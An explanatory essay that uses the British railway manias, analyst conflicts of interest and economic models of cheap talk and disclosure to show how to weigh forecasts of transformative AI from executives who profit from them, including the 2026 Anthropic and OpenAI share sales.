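# What past investment manias teach about judging claims of imminent transformative AI

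## The claims, the money behind them, and three questions to keep apart

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect of that size, but the heads of the largest AI companies think one could within a few years. In November 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, raised more money in its first public sale of shares than any company before it. So much of the best-informed testimony about when transformative AI will arrive comes from people who profit if it arrives soon.

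Promoters of railways, electric power and the internet made similar promises. They were right that the technology mattered, but many people who bought the shares still lost money. An investment mania is a period in which money pours into a new field at prices that later fall steeply, so nobody can be sure a boom is a mania until prices have fallen. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) cites the economist Dario Perkins, who explains that people argue during a boom about which measures of value still apply, and enthusiasts can easily reply that things are different now. Whether the AI boom is a mania is therefore an open question.

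Railways, electricity and the internet are also what economists call general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across most of the economy. They are a better comparison for AI than the craze for tulip bulbs because they were useful.

### What the claims are about

People use different standards to judge when very advanced AI has arrived. The definition of transformative AI by its economic effect goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy compared the change to the agricultural or industrial revolution. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prefers the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which its 2018 charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

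The most detailed version is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It uses a computer the way a remote employee does, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

AGI and powerful AI are defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the rest of society. A system could meet every item on Amodei's list while national output stayed nearly flat for some years, if hospitals, builders and courts took that long to reorganise around it. Amodei allows for part of this, adding that slow responses from the physical world or from other software may hold the system back. Two forecasters may give different dates only because they are using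 different definitions.

The claims also differ in how people can check them. A capability claim is about what an AI system can do now, while a timeline claim is about when AI will reach a given ability or effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) contains both. The company reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An outsider with enough access could test that capability claim. The company also wrote that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a timeline claim that no test available today can settle.

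Even the capability claim depends on OpenAI's own account, since the company chose the goal, defined "automated research intern" and took the measurements. It reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. That fits the definition, which includes human direction, but a reader who saw only the term might have expected more autonomy.

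### What the company heads said in 2026

Amodei's claims about when powerful AI will arrive have varied in strength. In January he wrote that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", that it could also be considerably further out, and that there was a very strong chance of it within the next few years. He relies mainly on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. Some months later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI will probably follow if those laws hold for only another year or two, and he put AI in a class with nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "has been advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry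 to slow down.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to electricity instead. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), they describe power lines arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s and then write that "this is happening again with AI". They add that "the economy is beginning to reshape around AI", and that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

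Their dated forecast is ambiguous. In June, Altman and Pachocki listed an automated AI researcher as a goal, but said only that AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the research in tandem with staff by March 2028. In September, OpenAI gave the same month for the automated researcher itself. These are different achievements, so anyone judging the forecast in 2028 will have to decide which one OpenAI predicted. People who repeat the claim also tend to drop "may", "could" and "if the scaling laws continue", which a fair account would keep.

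### Three statements that can come apart

Talk of a coming transformation tends to bundle together three statements:

1. The technology works and keeps improving.
2. It will change the economy by a given date.
3. It will repay the people who invest in it now.

Suppose a company called Harrow builds a strawberry-picking robot, and its founder announces that robots will pick most of the country's crop by 2030. The robot might work well and keep improving, but growers might take until 2040 to buy it because their rows are too close together for its wheels. Or growers might switch by 2030, but six rivals sell similar robots and push the price down to what one costs to make, so shoppers get cheap strawberries while Harrow's shareholders earn very little. Or the robot might stop improving in 2027 but already be good enough for the founder's prediction to come true. Harrow's earliest investors could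 even profit from a robot that doesn't work, if they sell their shares to someone more optimistic before the failure is widely known.

*Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), a short review of earlier technology booms by EconoFact, a network of economists, names two of these outcomes "dashed expectations" and a "profitability bust". Under dashed expectations, the technology pays off in certain sectors but does little for productivity or profits across the whole economy in the short to medium term, often because people take longer than expected to develop the skills and products that would make full use of it. In a profitability bust, the gains are real but investors fail to capture them as profit. AI companies could then shrink and merge while everyone else went on benefiting from AI. The review uses the internet to illustrate both outcomes, which suggests that they are easier to separate in theory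 than in the historical record.

The question of who gets repaid involves two more terms. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as track, cables, chips and data centers, and it can go wrong because companies build more than anyone needs yet. A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and it can go wrong because investors pay more than the company's future profits will justify. EconoFact notes that the two errors usually go together. Overbuilding, though, at least leaves the track in the ground. Brian Levitt, a strategist at the fund manager Invesco, makes this point about AI, on which the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Ren and Reinicke quote him saying that construction may outrun what the economy needs for a while, as it did before, and that this "doesn't mean that the rail tracks weren't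 finished".

A company can be overvalued even if its product succeeds. Suppose investors value Harrow at $10 billion, which is 100 times its annual earnings of $100 million. Over the next five years the robot sells well and profits triple to $300 million. But by then Harrow is an ordinary farm-machinery company, and buyers will pay only 15 times earnings, which makes it worth $4.5 billion. Anyone who bought at the start has lost 55% of their money, leaving aside any dividends.

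The same calculation can be roughly applied to real prices. At one point in 2000, according to Ren and Reinicke, shares in Cisco, which makes networking equipment for the internet, cost over 200 times the company's earnings of the previous twelve months. In January 2026 the figure for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was under 50. If investors eventually settle on 20 times earnings, someone who buys at 200 times earnings needs profits to grow tenfold to break even, while someone who buys at 50 times needs them to grow two and a half times.

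Careful readers disagree even about AI developers' current earnings, so nobody should hold a firm view about their profits in 2032. Before a US company sells shares to the public, it must file a disclosure document with the regulator, usually on a form called the S-1. When Anthropic filed its S-1 in October, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) headlined their article *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that the company is profitable. On his reading, Anthropic took in a net $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, and the $80 billion "loss" is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on paper rose with the value of the shares.

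### What the speakers stand to gain

An interested party is a speaker who gains or loses money depending on whether listeners believe the claim. Such a speaker may still be sincere and right.

Amodei is an interested party, and the sums involved are very large. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, and sold about 980 million of them. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. That price was about 41% above what private investors had paid in May, and it valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. After one day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Nvidia also sells the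 chips on which AI companies spend much of their money, so it benefits from public belief in the boom both as a shareholder and as a supplier.

OpenAI's leaders are at an earlier stage of the same process. Altman and Pachocki's essay is dated June 8, 2026, the day the company announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for its own share sale. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion and noted that it was losing more money than it made. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer quoted in the article, thought the company had few other places to find the capital it needs. Investors were certainly among the essay's readers, though the matching dates do not prove that Altman and Pachocki wrote with them in mind.

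Anthropic's share price is tied unusually directly to predictions of how soon transformative AI will arrive. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. On that reading, much of what shareholders paid for is the claim that AI will soon build its own successors.

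Bold claims about AI can also benefit the companies making them in less obvious ways. A business that expects AI to take over much of its office work has a reason to sign a contract this year. Engineers who own shares in their employer, or hope to, have a reason to join the company with the boldest claims, and EconoFact reports that pay for the top people in the field has soared. The claims can also support policies that help a company. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing of models above a certain size, and Anthropic has promised substantial money to promote its proposals. Anthropic has also argued for export controls on chips. These rules may well be wise, but they would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and the chip controls fall hardest on Chinese ones.

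The warnings of catastrophe complicate this picture because they hardly sound like salesmanship, although a warning that a product may be able to end the world also implies that it is powerful. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A writer at Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a "positioning statement". In September, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules to suit itself. His call for a slowdown came weeks before the share sale, when a promise of speed might have been the easier pitch. It also came after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and Amodei wrote that developers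 need not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.

Sceptics can be interested parties as well. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and makes a profit if the price drops and they can be bought back for less, so a short seller stands to profit from persuading the public that AI is a bubble. Software firms, publishers and consultants whose products AI might replace have reasons to tell customers that it isn't ready. A fund manager who kept clients out of AI shares looks foolish for as long as the boom lasts. Commentators have a market to serve too. Ren and Reinicke report that more than 12,000 news stories used the phrase "AI bubble" in November 2025, about as many as in the previous ten months combined.

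The two camps have often bet money on different claims. A short seller profits when the share price falls, which can happen even if AI does everything its makers said it would. A short seller's warning of a bubble therefore bears on whether today's buyers will get their money back. It is weak evidence about what AI can do or when it will affect the economy.

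## How much a claim should count when the speaker profits from it

The people who know most about AI often stand to profit from it, so a forecaster who ignored everyone with a financial stake would throw away some of the best evidence. It makes more sense to use Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, to work out how far each claim should move an estimate.

### The arithmetic

The rule is simplest in odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update on the evidence, multiply:

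odds after hearing it = odds before hearing it × likelihood ratio

The founder of Harrow, the imaginary maker of strawberry-picking robots, announces that robots will pick most of the country's crop by 2030. Before hearing him, a forecaster puts the chance at 20%. She thinks he would make the announcement 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false, since he needs investors either way. The likelihood ratio is 95/70, or about 1.36, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.34. Her probability therefore rises by five points, to about 25%.

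Counting companies gives the same result. Suppose there are 100 companies like Harrow, and the founder's prediction would come true at 20 of them. Founders at 19 of those 20 make the prediction, as do founders at 56 of the other 80. The forecaster hears 75 predictions, and 19 of them, about 25%, are right.

Suppose the prediction comes instead from a large grower who has tried the robots and owns no shares in Harrow. The forecaster thinks he would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds rise to 2.25 and her estimate rises to 69%.

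| What the forecaster hears | Chance of hearing it if the prediction is true | Chance of hearing it if the prediction is false | Likelihood ratio | Her 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder makes the prediction | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 25% |
| The grower makes the prediction | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| The founder, asked directly, won't make it | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 4% |

The founder is slightly more likely than the grower to speak up when the prediction is true, but his announcement is much weaker evidence because he would also make it 70% of the time when the prediction is false. If that figure were 40%, his announcement would raise her estimate to 37%. If it were 90%, her estimate would barely change, to 21%.

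Nobody can measure these percentages precisely, and a forecaster who wants to believe the founder can always pick ones that support him. But to make even a rough guess, she has to ask whether he would have made the claim even if it were false. The answer depends on the wording as well as the speaker. Almost any founder would say that robots will one day pick fruit, so she learns nothing from hearing it. Fewer would promise growers a particular picking speed by next June, because everyone will know by then whether they kept the promise.

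### When an interested speaker is worth hearing

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their models predict which statements from an interested party carry information.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose listener acts on what he hears, and shows that when their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a founder knows the quality of his robot, which growers think is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The growers want to place an order that matches its quality, but the founder would like them to order as if it were 10 points better. If they took his figures at face value, he would add 10. They would learn to subtract 10, so he would add 20, and soon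 they would learn nothing from exact figures.

The founder can still credibly send two vague messages, "poor" for any score below 30 and "good" for any score above it. Growers who hear "poor" order as if the quality were 15, the middle of that range, and growers who hear "good" order as if it were 65. A founder whose robot scores exactly 30 wants an order that suits 40. Both messages miss that by 25, so he is indifferent between them, while founders with lower scores prefer "poor" and those with higher scores prefer "good". If founders wanted orders to run 25 points or more too high, no boundary would work and growers would learn nothing from the messages.

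The model therefore predicts that talk gets vaguer as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can convey the whole truth when both sides want the same thing, and it conveys nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Company heads fall in between, since they want to sell but also want customers and investors to come back.

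A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who did not believe what it implies. In the economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 example, talented workers buy more education than less talented ones, which lets employers tell them apart. Harrow could offer a full refund on any robot that fails to pick 90% of the ripe fruit. On 1,000 robots at $200,000 each, that guarantee would cost almost nothing if the robots work and $200 million if they don't, so a founder who expected them to fail would be reluctant to offer it. A lavish launch party would not be a costly signal, however expensive, because it costs the same whether or not the robots work.

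Disclosure is different because the listener can check what the speaker reveals. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can hide data about his product but cannot misreport it. If revealing data is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer does best to assume that whatever the salesman holds back is very bad. The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

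Suppose five robot makers have run field trials in which their machines picked 95%, 80%, 65%, 50% and 35% of the ripe fruit. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 65%. The makers at 95% and 80% gain by publishing, so they do. The remaining three average 50%, so the maker at 65% publishes too. Then the maker at 50% does the same, and the only silent company must be the one at 35%.

Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently in 1981. According to course slides from Duke University (2025), it requires that disclosure be free and that buyers know the company has the information. The second condition often fails. If buyers can't tell whether a company ran a trial, its silence may only mean that it didn't. So it is a worse sign when an AI company leaves out a result it always used to publish than when it doesn't mention a test that outsiders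 have no reason to think it ran.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and most real statements fall between them. A chief executive's forecast is hard to check today, but a wildly wrong one will embarrass him later.

Finally, a claim against interest is one that would lose the speaker money if people believed it. If Harrow's founder admits that robots won't pick most of the crop by 2030, the forecaster should take him very seriously, because he would hardly ever say so if he thought otherwise. OpenAI gave a mild example when it reported that more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. Sometimes it is unclear whether a claim helps or hurts the speaker, as when a company warns that its own product may be catastrophically powerful.

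### Echoes and sincere enthusiasts

Now suppose that ten robot founders, rather than one, predict that robots will pick most of the crop by 2030, and that each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.36. If the founders reached that view independently, the forecaster can multiply by 1.36 ten times, which raises her estimate from 20% to 84%. If all ten got it from the same consultant's report, she should count the claim only once and stay near 25%.

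A useful test of whether two speakers' claims are independent is whether the second would have said something different if the first had been wrong. A journalist who quotes a founder fails this test, and so does a bank whose sales projection starts from the founder's figures, however detailed the projection is. The test applies to doubters too. The 12,000 news stories that used the phrase "AI bubble" in November 2025 surely contained far fewer than 12,000 independent judgments.

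Sincere speakers can also give a skewed picture as a group, because enthusiasts are more likely to enter a field. People tend to miss this because they relax once they decide that a speaker is sincere. Suppose 1,000 engineers honestly estimate the chance that robots will take over strawberry picking by 2030, and their answers range from 5% to 60%, with an average of 20%. The ones who quit their jobs to start robot companies will come mostly from the top of that range, so a survey of founders might average 50% even though nobody lied.

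Auctions work the same way. Milgrom shows that the winner tends to have overestimated the value of the prize, because the most optimistic bidder wins.

A sincere founder's prediction can therefore have as poor a likelihood ratio as a dishonest one's, because he too makes it in most of the cases where it is false. Costly signals are limited for the same reason. A founder who puts his life savings into Harrow has shown that he believes in the robots, but many people have believed in things that failed.

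### Share recommendations

The best evidence on how a financial interest affects forecasts comes from investment banks. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter runs the sale for a large fee. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. An analyst who recommends the company's shares might know the company unusually well, or might be protecting the bank's relationship with a client.

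*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. It compared 112 "buy" recommendations from the lead underwriter's own analysts with 102 from analysts elsewhere. A year after the recommendation, the shares picked by underwriters' analysts had done 5.3% worse on average than those of similar-sized companies, while the shares picked by other analysts had done 13.1% better. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had just been falling, while other analysts tended to recommend shares that had been rising.

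To test whether underwriters just had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared recommendations within each of 14 large banks, setting those for the bank's own clients against those for other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14, the recommendations did better for companies the bank hadn't underwritten. If underwriting a company made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time.

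Their data also allow a rough check on how informative an underwriter's "buy" recommendation was. Over two years, shares recommended only by their own underwriter trailed the benchmark by 18.1% on average, while shares nobody recommended trailed it by 2.3% and shares recommended only by outsiders beat it by 45%. After adjusting for company size and industry, Michaely and Womack found no significant effect from the underwriter's own recommendation. For anyone holding the shares for two years, its likelihood ratio was about 1, so it was barely evidence. The groups were small (63 companies in one and 44 in another), and all came from a single two-year window.

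Investors discounted the underwriters' advice somewhat. Prices rose 2.7% around an underwriter's recommendation and 4.4% around anyone else's, though the later results suggest investors should have discounted the underwriters' advice more.

Later research gives stronger evidence that analysts are biased than that investors are misled. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) studied companies whose business a bank might want to win, as well as existing clients. They found that analysts made more optimistic recommendations when banking revenue mattered more to their employer. But investors seemed to discount those recommendations properly, and the shares' later performance was unrelated to the size of the conflict. In other later data, lead underwriters' recommendations lagged only in the top category, "Strong Buy".

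Michaely and Womack couldn't fully separate deliberate bias from honest bias, since companies may hire whichever bank likes them most. So they described the results to 26 finance professionals and asked which explanation was more convincing. All 13 investment managers chose conflict of interest. So did 10 of the 13 investment bankers, even though that answer went against their own interest, but this shows only what the bankers believed.

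### Costs and passengers on large projects

Promoters of large construction projects have to publish estimates before building starts, so their claims are easy to check afterwards. Railway promoters in nineteenth-century Britain also hired experts to produce such estimates. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all of them was 28%. Rail projects went over by 44.7% on average, compared with 20.4% for road projects and 33.8% for tunnels and bridges.

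The researchers argued that honest mistakes should fall in both directions and shrink as forecasters gain experience. The errors they studied fell overwhelmingly in one direction, so they concluded that lying was the best explanation. They conceded that they had no final proof, which would require interviewing the forecasters.

Their argument doesn't rule out an honest explanation. If a government receives ten sincere estimates for ten possible railways and builds the cheapest-looking one, it will tend to build the one whose forecaster underestimated the cost most. Experience wouldn't remove this bias, because the same selection happens every time. A comment on the study, published in Access Magazine (2016), similarly describes those who knowingly falsify numbers as corrupt but says those who earnestly believe in their low costs and high ridership are more common.

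Demand forecasts give a cleaner comparison because rail and road forecasts erred so differently. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) covers 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. Rail forecasts were 106% too high on average, meaning that planners expected more than twice as many passengers as came. Including two unusual German projects lowers that figure to 65%. Half of the road forecasts were also off by more than 20%, but they missed in both directions, and actual traffic averaged 9.5% above the forecast.

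Motive may explain some of the difference. In the cost study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculated that road planners gain less from flattering numbers because most US highway money goes to states by formula, while rail projects, bridges and tunnels more often have to win votes. Forecasters with little to gain can also go badly wrong. After the oil crises of the 1970s, Danish planners assumed that traffic would stay low, and they were still underestimating it years after it had recovered.

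A forecaster can at least correct for a steady bias. Leaving out the same two German projects, actual rail traffic averaged 51.4% below the forecast. If the forecast is 100,000 passengers a day, a better estimate is therefore about 49,000, with a wide margin of error. This correction is possible only because there are dozens of finished railways to compare. The pattern may extend beyond transport. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), comparative studies show that other kinds of project are just as prone to inaccurate forecasts.

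### What US law makes expensive to say

A promoter's claims also carry different legal risks depending on what he says and where he says it. Vague promotion, which American lawyers call puffery, carries almost none. If Harrow's founder says that robots will change farming forever, an investor who loses money will struggle to name a fact the founder got wrong.

Specific forecasts get some protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, which Congress added in 1995, investors who sue over a wrong forecast generally lose in any of these cases:

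- The company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
- The forecast was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect an investor's decision.
- The investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

The last of these fully protects a speaker who sincerely believes the forecast. The section also creates no duty to update a forecast, so a company can leave an old one on its website after the person who made it has stopped believing it.

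This safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Under a similar court doctrine called "bespeaks caution", adequate warnings can protect a forecast. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use this doctrine too.

The rules are much stricter for a registration statement such as the S-1. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets a buyer sue everyone who signed the statement, and every director, if it contains an untrue statement of material fact or is misleading because of an omission. The safe harbor doesn't apply to statements made in connection with a company's first public share sale. So a revenue figure deserves more weight in a company's S-1 than in an executive's essay.

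The risk warnings in a securities filing deserve less weight. A company can get into serious trouble for omitting a risk but very little for listing one that never happens, so its lawyers list nearly everything. Anthropic's filing has 90 pages of risk disclosures (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Most of those warnings would be there whether or not the directors worried about them.

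Strict liability may also keep true good news out of a company's offering document. *Conflict or Credibility*, a defence of the conflicted analysts, argues that banks' glowing research let companies signal good inside information that was too legally risky to state outright. If that were the main explanation, the stocks underwriters recommended should have done better than those others recommended, but in Michaely and Womack's sample they did worse.

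Investors may soon hear more from companies when those companies have the most to gain from optimism. Gun-jumping rules limit what a company can say while it is going public. In May 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome changes to them, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) explains that the SEC has proposed letting companies continue more of their ordinary communications around a share sale.

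### Is this an ad hominem fallacy?

A founder's profit from a claim is a reason to give his word less weight, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Someone who dismissed the claim as false for that reason could fairly be accused of attacking the speaker instead of answering what he said. The founder's announcement still raised the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 25%, and it could have lowered the estimate only if he were more likely to make the prediction when it was false than when it was true.

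A speaker's motive matters when the listener is relying on his word. It doesn't weaken an argument she can follow herself or data she can check. If Harrow's founder says that growers could switch by 2030 because new strawberry varieties grow in wider rows, she can measure the rows. If he gives her the results of a field trial that any grower can repeat, his shares in the company don't change how many strawberries the robot picks. Milgrom's salesman also profits from the sale, but a buyer can rely on whatever data he shows because he can't misreport it.

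The founder chooses which data to show, however, and his motive can influence that choice. The forecaster can accept every number in the founder's trial and still ask how many other trials he ran.

Many AI claims mix testimony with argument, and it helps to separate them. When Amodei says that powerful AI will probably arrive if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, a listener can check the published evidence for those laws and decide whether the conclusion follows, regardless of Amodei's shares in Anthropic. His shares do matter when he says that progress inside the industry has recently become drastically faster, because he is partly asking people to take his word for things they can't see.

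## Demand forecasts by hired experts: the British railway manias

In the 1830s and 1840s, anyone who wanted to build a railway in Britain had to forecast its traffic and defend the forecast before committees of Parliament, while rivals' lawyers looked for mistakes. The forecasters worked for interested parties, and within a few years the railways' accounts showed how accurate the forecasts had been.

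Britain had two railway manias in the 1830s and 1840s. The smaller peaked in 1836 and collapsed in 1837. The larger, usually called the Railway Mania, peaked in 1845, and share prices then slid for about five years. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) reconstructs both from newspapers, pamphlets and parliamentary records. He argues that investors in the second mania could have worked out in advance that they would lose money.

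### How promoters got a railway approved

Promoters started with a prospectus, usually a newspaper advertisement giving the route, the capital they wanted and often the return they expected. It also listed a provisional committee of supporters, headed by a lord where possible. Investors put down a small deposit and received scrip, a certificate that entitled them to shares if the railway went ahead. They could sell the scrip immediately, so many people applied for it without intending to become shareholders.

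The promoters then needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners along the route to sell. Committees of both houses heard witnesses for and against each bill. During the first mania they also had to report whether revenue would cover running costs and leave a profit, because members feared that a company would dig up private land and then abandon the line. If the bill passed, the company made calls on its shareholders for the rest of the capital during construction, which could take several years.

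Promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to estimate revenue. The traffic takers posted observers along existing roads, usually for two weeks, to count stagecoaches day and night. They assumed about ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach, doubled the total to allow for the extra passengers a railway would attract, and multiplied by a fare of about two pence a mile. For freight, they counted only goods already moving by road and made no allowance for growth.

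If the experts counted 20 four-horse coaches a day on a 50-mile road, they would estimate 200 passengers, at ten to a coach, and forecast 400 by rail. At a fare of two pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, those 400 passengers would bring in about £167 a day, or £61,000 a year.

The assumption that a railway would double passenger traffic rested on very little evidence. On the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, daily passengers had risen from about 450 by coach to as many as 1,200 by train. In 1832 the promoters of the London and Birmingham Railway used that result to present a doubling as a cautious forecast. Parliament passed their bill, and later promoters cited it as a precedent. Estimates of running costs had an even weaker basis. One engineer admitted that these costs were hard to estimate and justified his figure of 33% of revenue mainly by noting that it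 was the most common one in other companies' submissions.

Traffic takers had a reason to favor their clients, and there were stories of sheep being walked back and forth past an observation point to inflate the freight count. Coach traffic was harder to inflate because the government taxed coaches by capacity. Its Stamp Office therefore knew how many seats ran on each route, and its clerks gave sworn statements to the committees. Opponents also brought their own traffic takers.

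### How the forecasts of the 1830s turned out

In 1975 the historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 estimates for six prominent railways with their results in 1843. Odlyzko adds up the figures:

| Six railways together | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Result as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.69 million | £11.60 million | 204% |
| Passenger revenue | £613,000 | £554,000 | 90% |
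| Freight revenue | £433,000 | £287,000 | 66% |
| Total revenue | £1,046,000 | £841,000 | 80% |
| Running costs | £461,000 | £320,000 | 70% |
| Profit | £585,000 | £520,000 | 89% |
| Profit as a return on cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | |

The railways earned nearly as much profit as promised but cost twice as much to build, so the return was less than half the promised rate. Most of the shortfall came from the engineers' low cost estimates. The traffic takers did better than many modern forecasters. Planners of the rail projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied expected, on average, more than twice as many passengers as came.

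Revenue on the six lines ranged from 60% to 106% of the estimate and was still growing. Odlyzko calculates that by 1845 total revenue was within 5 to 10% of the forecast. He calls this astounding but concedes that the choice of date makes the forecasts look more accurate. The forecasters had predicted a single jump in traffic within a year or so of opening, followed by no growth. Real traffic started lower and kept rising, so it was bound to reach the forecast level at some point, and it happened to do so around 1845. The six lines are also a small sample, since they were all established and had only about a sixth of the industry's capital.

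The forecasts came out well partly because their errors cancelled. In the first half of 1843 the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than its promoters had predicted, but the average passenger paid 35% less per mile and travelled 20% less far than expected. Passenger revenue was therefore about 22% below forecast (1.5 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.78). By 1844–45, growth had brought the line's total revenue to within 7% of the estimate.

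### The lesson investors drew

The first mania came to look like a success. Construction continued through several bad years after the crash of 1837, and by 1843 Britain had a recognisable national network. By the mid-1840s railway dividends averaged 5 to 6%, and several lines paid 10%. Some people concluded that the boom had ended too early. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), a newspaper column, quotes Odlyzko as saying that the mania eventually paid off for shareholders who held on.

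Sceptics had been wrong about earlier railways. The weekly paper *John Bull* had predicted in 1835 that railways would bring no lasting advantage to shareholders or the public. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had thought it absurd that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton railways could be profitable, but by 1845 both were flourishing.

Investors also came to believe, wrongly, that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". Passenger numbers did exceed forecasts. The lines that merged into the Midland Railway had forecast a combined 551,000 passengers a year, and in 1845 the company carried 1.81 million. But passengers took shorter trips than the forecasters had assumed, and more of them travelled in the cheapest seats. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, reports that third-class traffic on the ten largest railways rose 187% between 1843 and 1846,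 while passenger receipts rose 41%.

The popular science writer Dionysius Lardner made things worse. In December 1835 he advised investors that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches had. He raised that to three times in a new edition the next June, and to four times in a lecture that August. Other scientists at the lecture objected that he had too little data, but a week later the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway were quoting "fourfold" to their shareholders. A government statistician, George Porter, repeated the figure in a standard reference book. An investor who saw it in all three places might not have realized that it came from Lardner each time.

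If railways quadrupled traffic, a traffic taker who forecast only a doubling was being extremely cautious. Investors therefore treated his forecast as a minimum, to which they could add whatever they hoped for.

They could have checked this with public figures. Promoters of the lines approved in 1836 had promised average returns of about 11.7%, and it was common knowledge that the lines had cost roughly twice the estimate. If revenue had matched the forecasts, shareholders would have received just under 6%, which is about what they got. If revenue had also been twice the forecast, they would have received the full 11.7%. In 1845 *The Times* reported that a witness had given Parliament tables in which estimated and actual traffic nearly matched, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed.

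### The second mania

Good harvests and low interest rates helped set off the second mania in 1844. Parliament's approvals came first, spending followed a year or two later, and revenue came last:

| Year | Miles of railway Parliament authorised | Money invested in railways | Revenue of all railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | £4.5 million |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | £5.0 million |
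| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | £6.1 million |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | £7.5 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | £8.4 million |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | £12.7 million |

The £44 million invested in 1847 was about 7% of national output and nearly as much as the national government's budget. It came overwhelmingly from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters.

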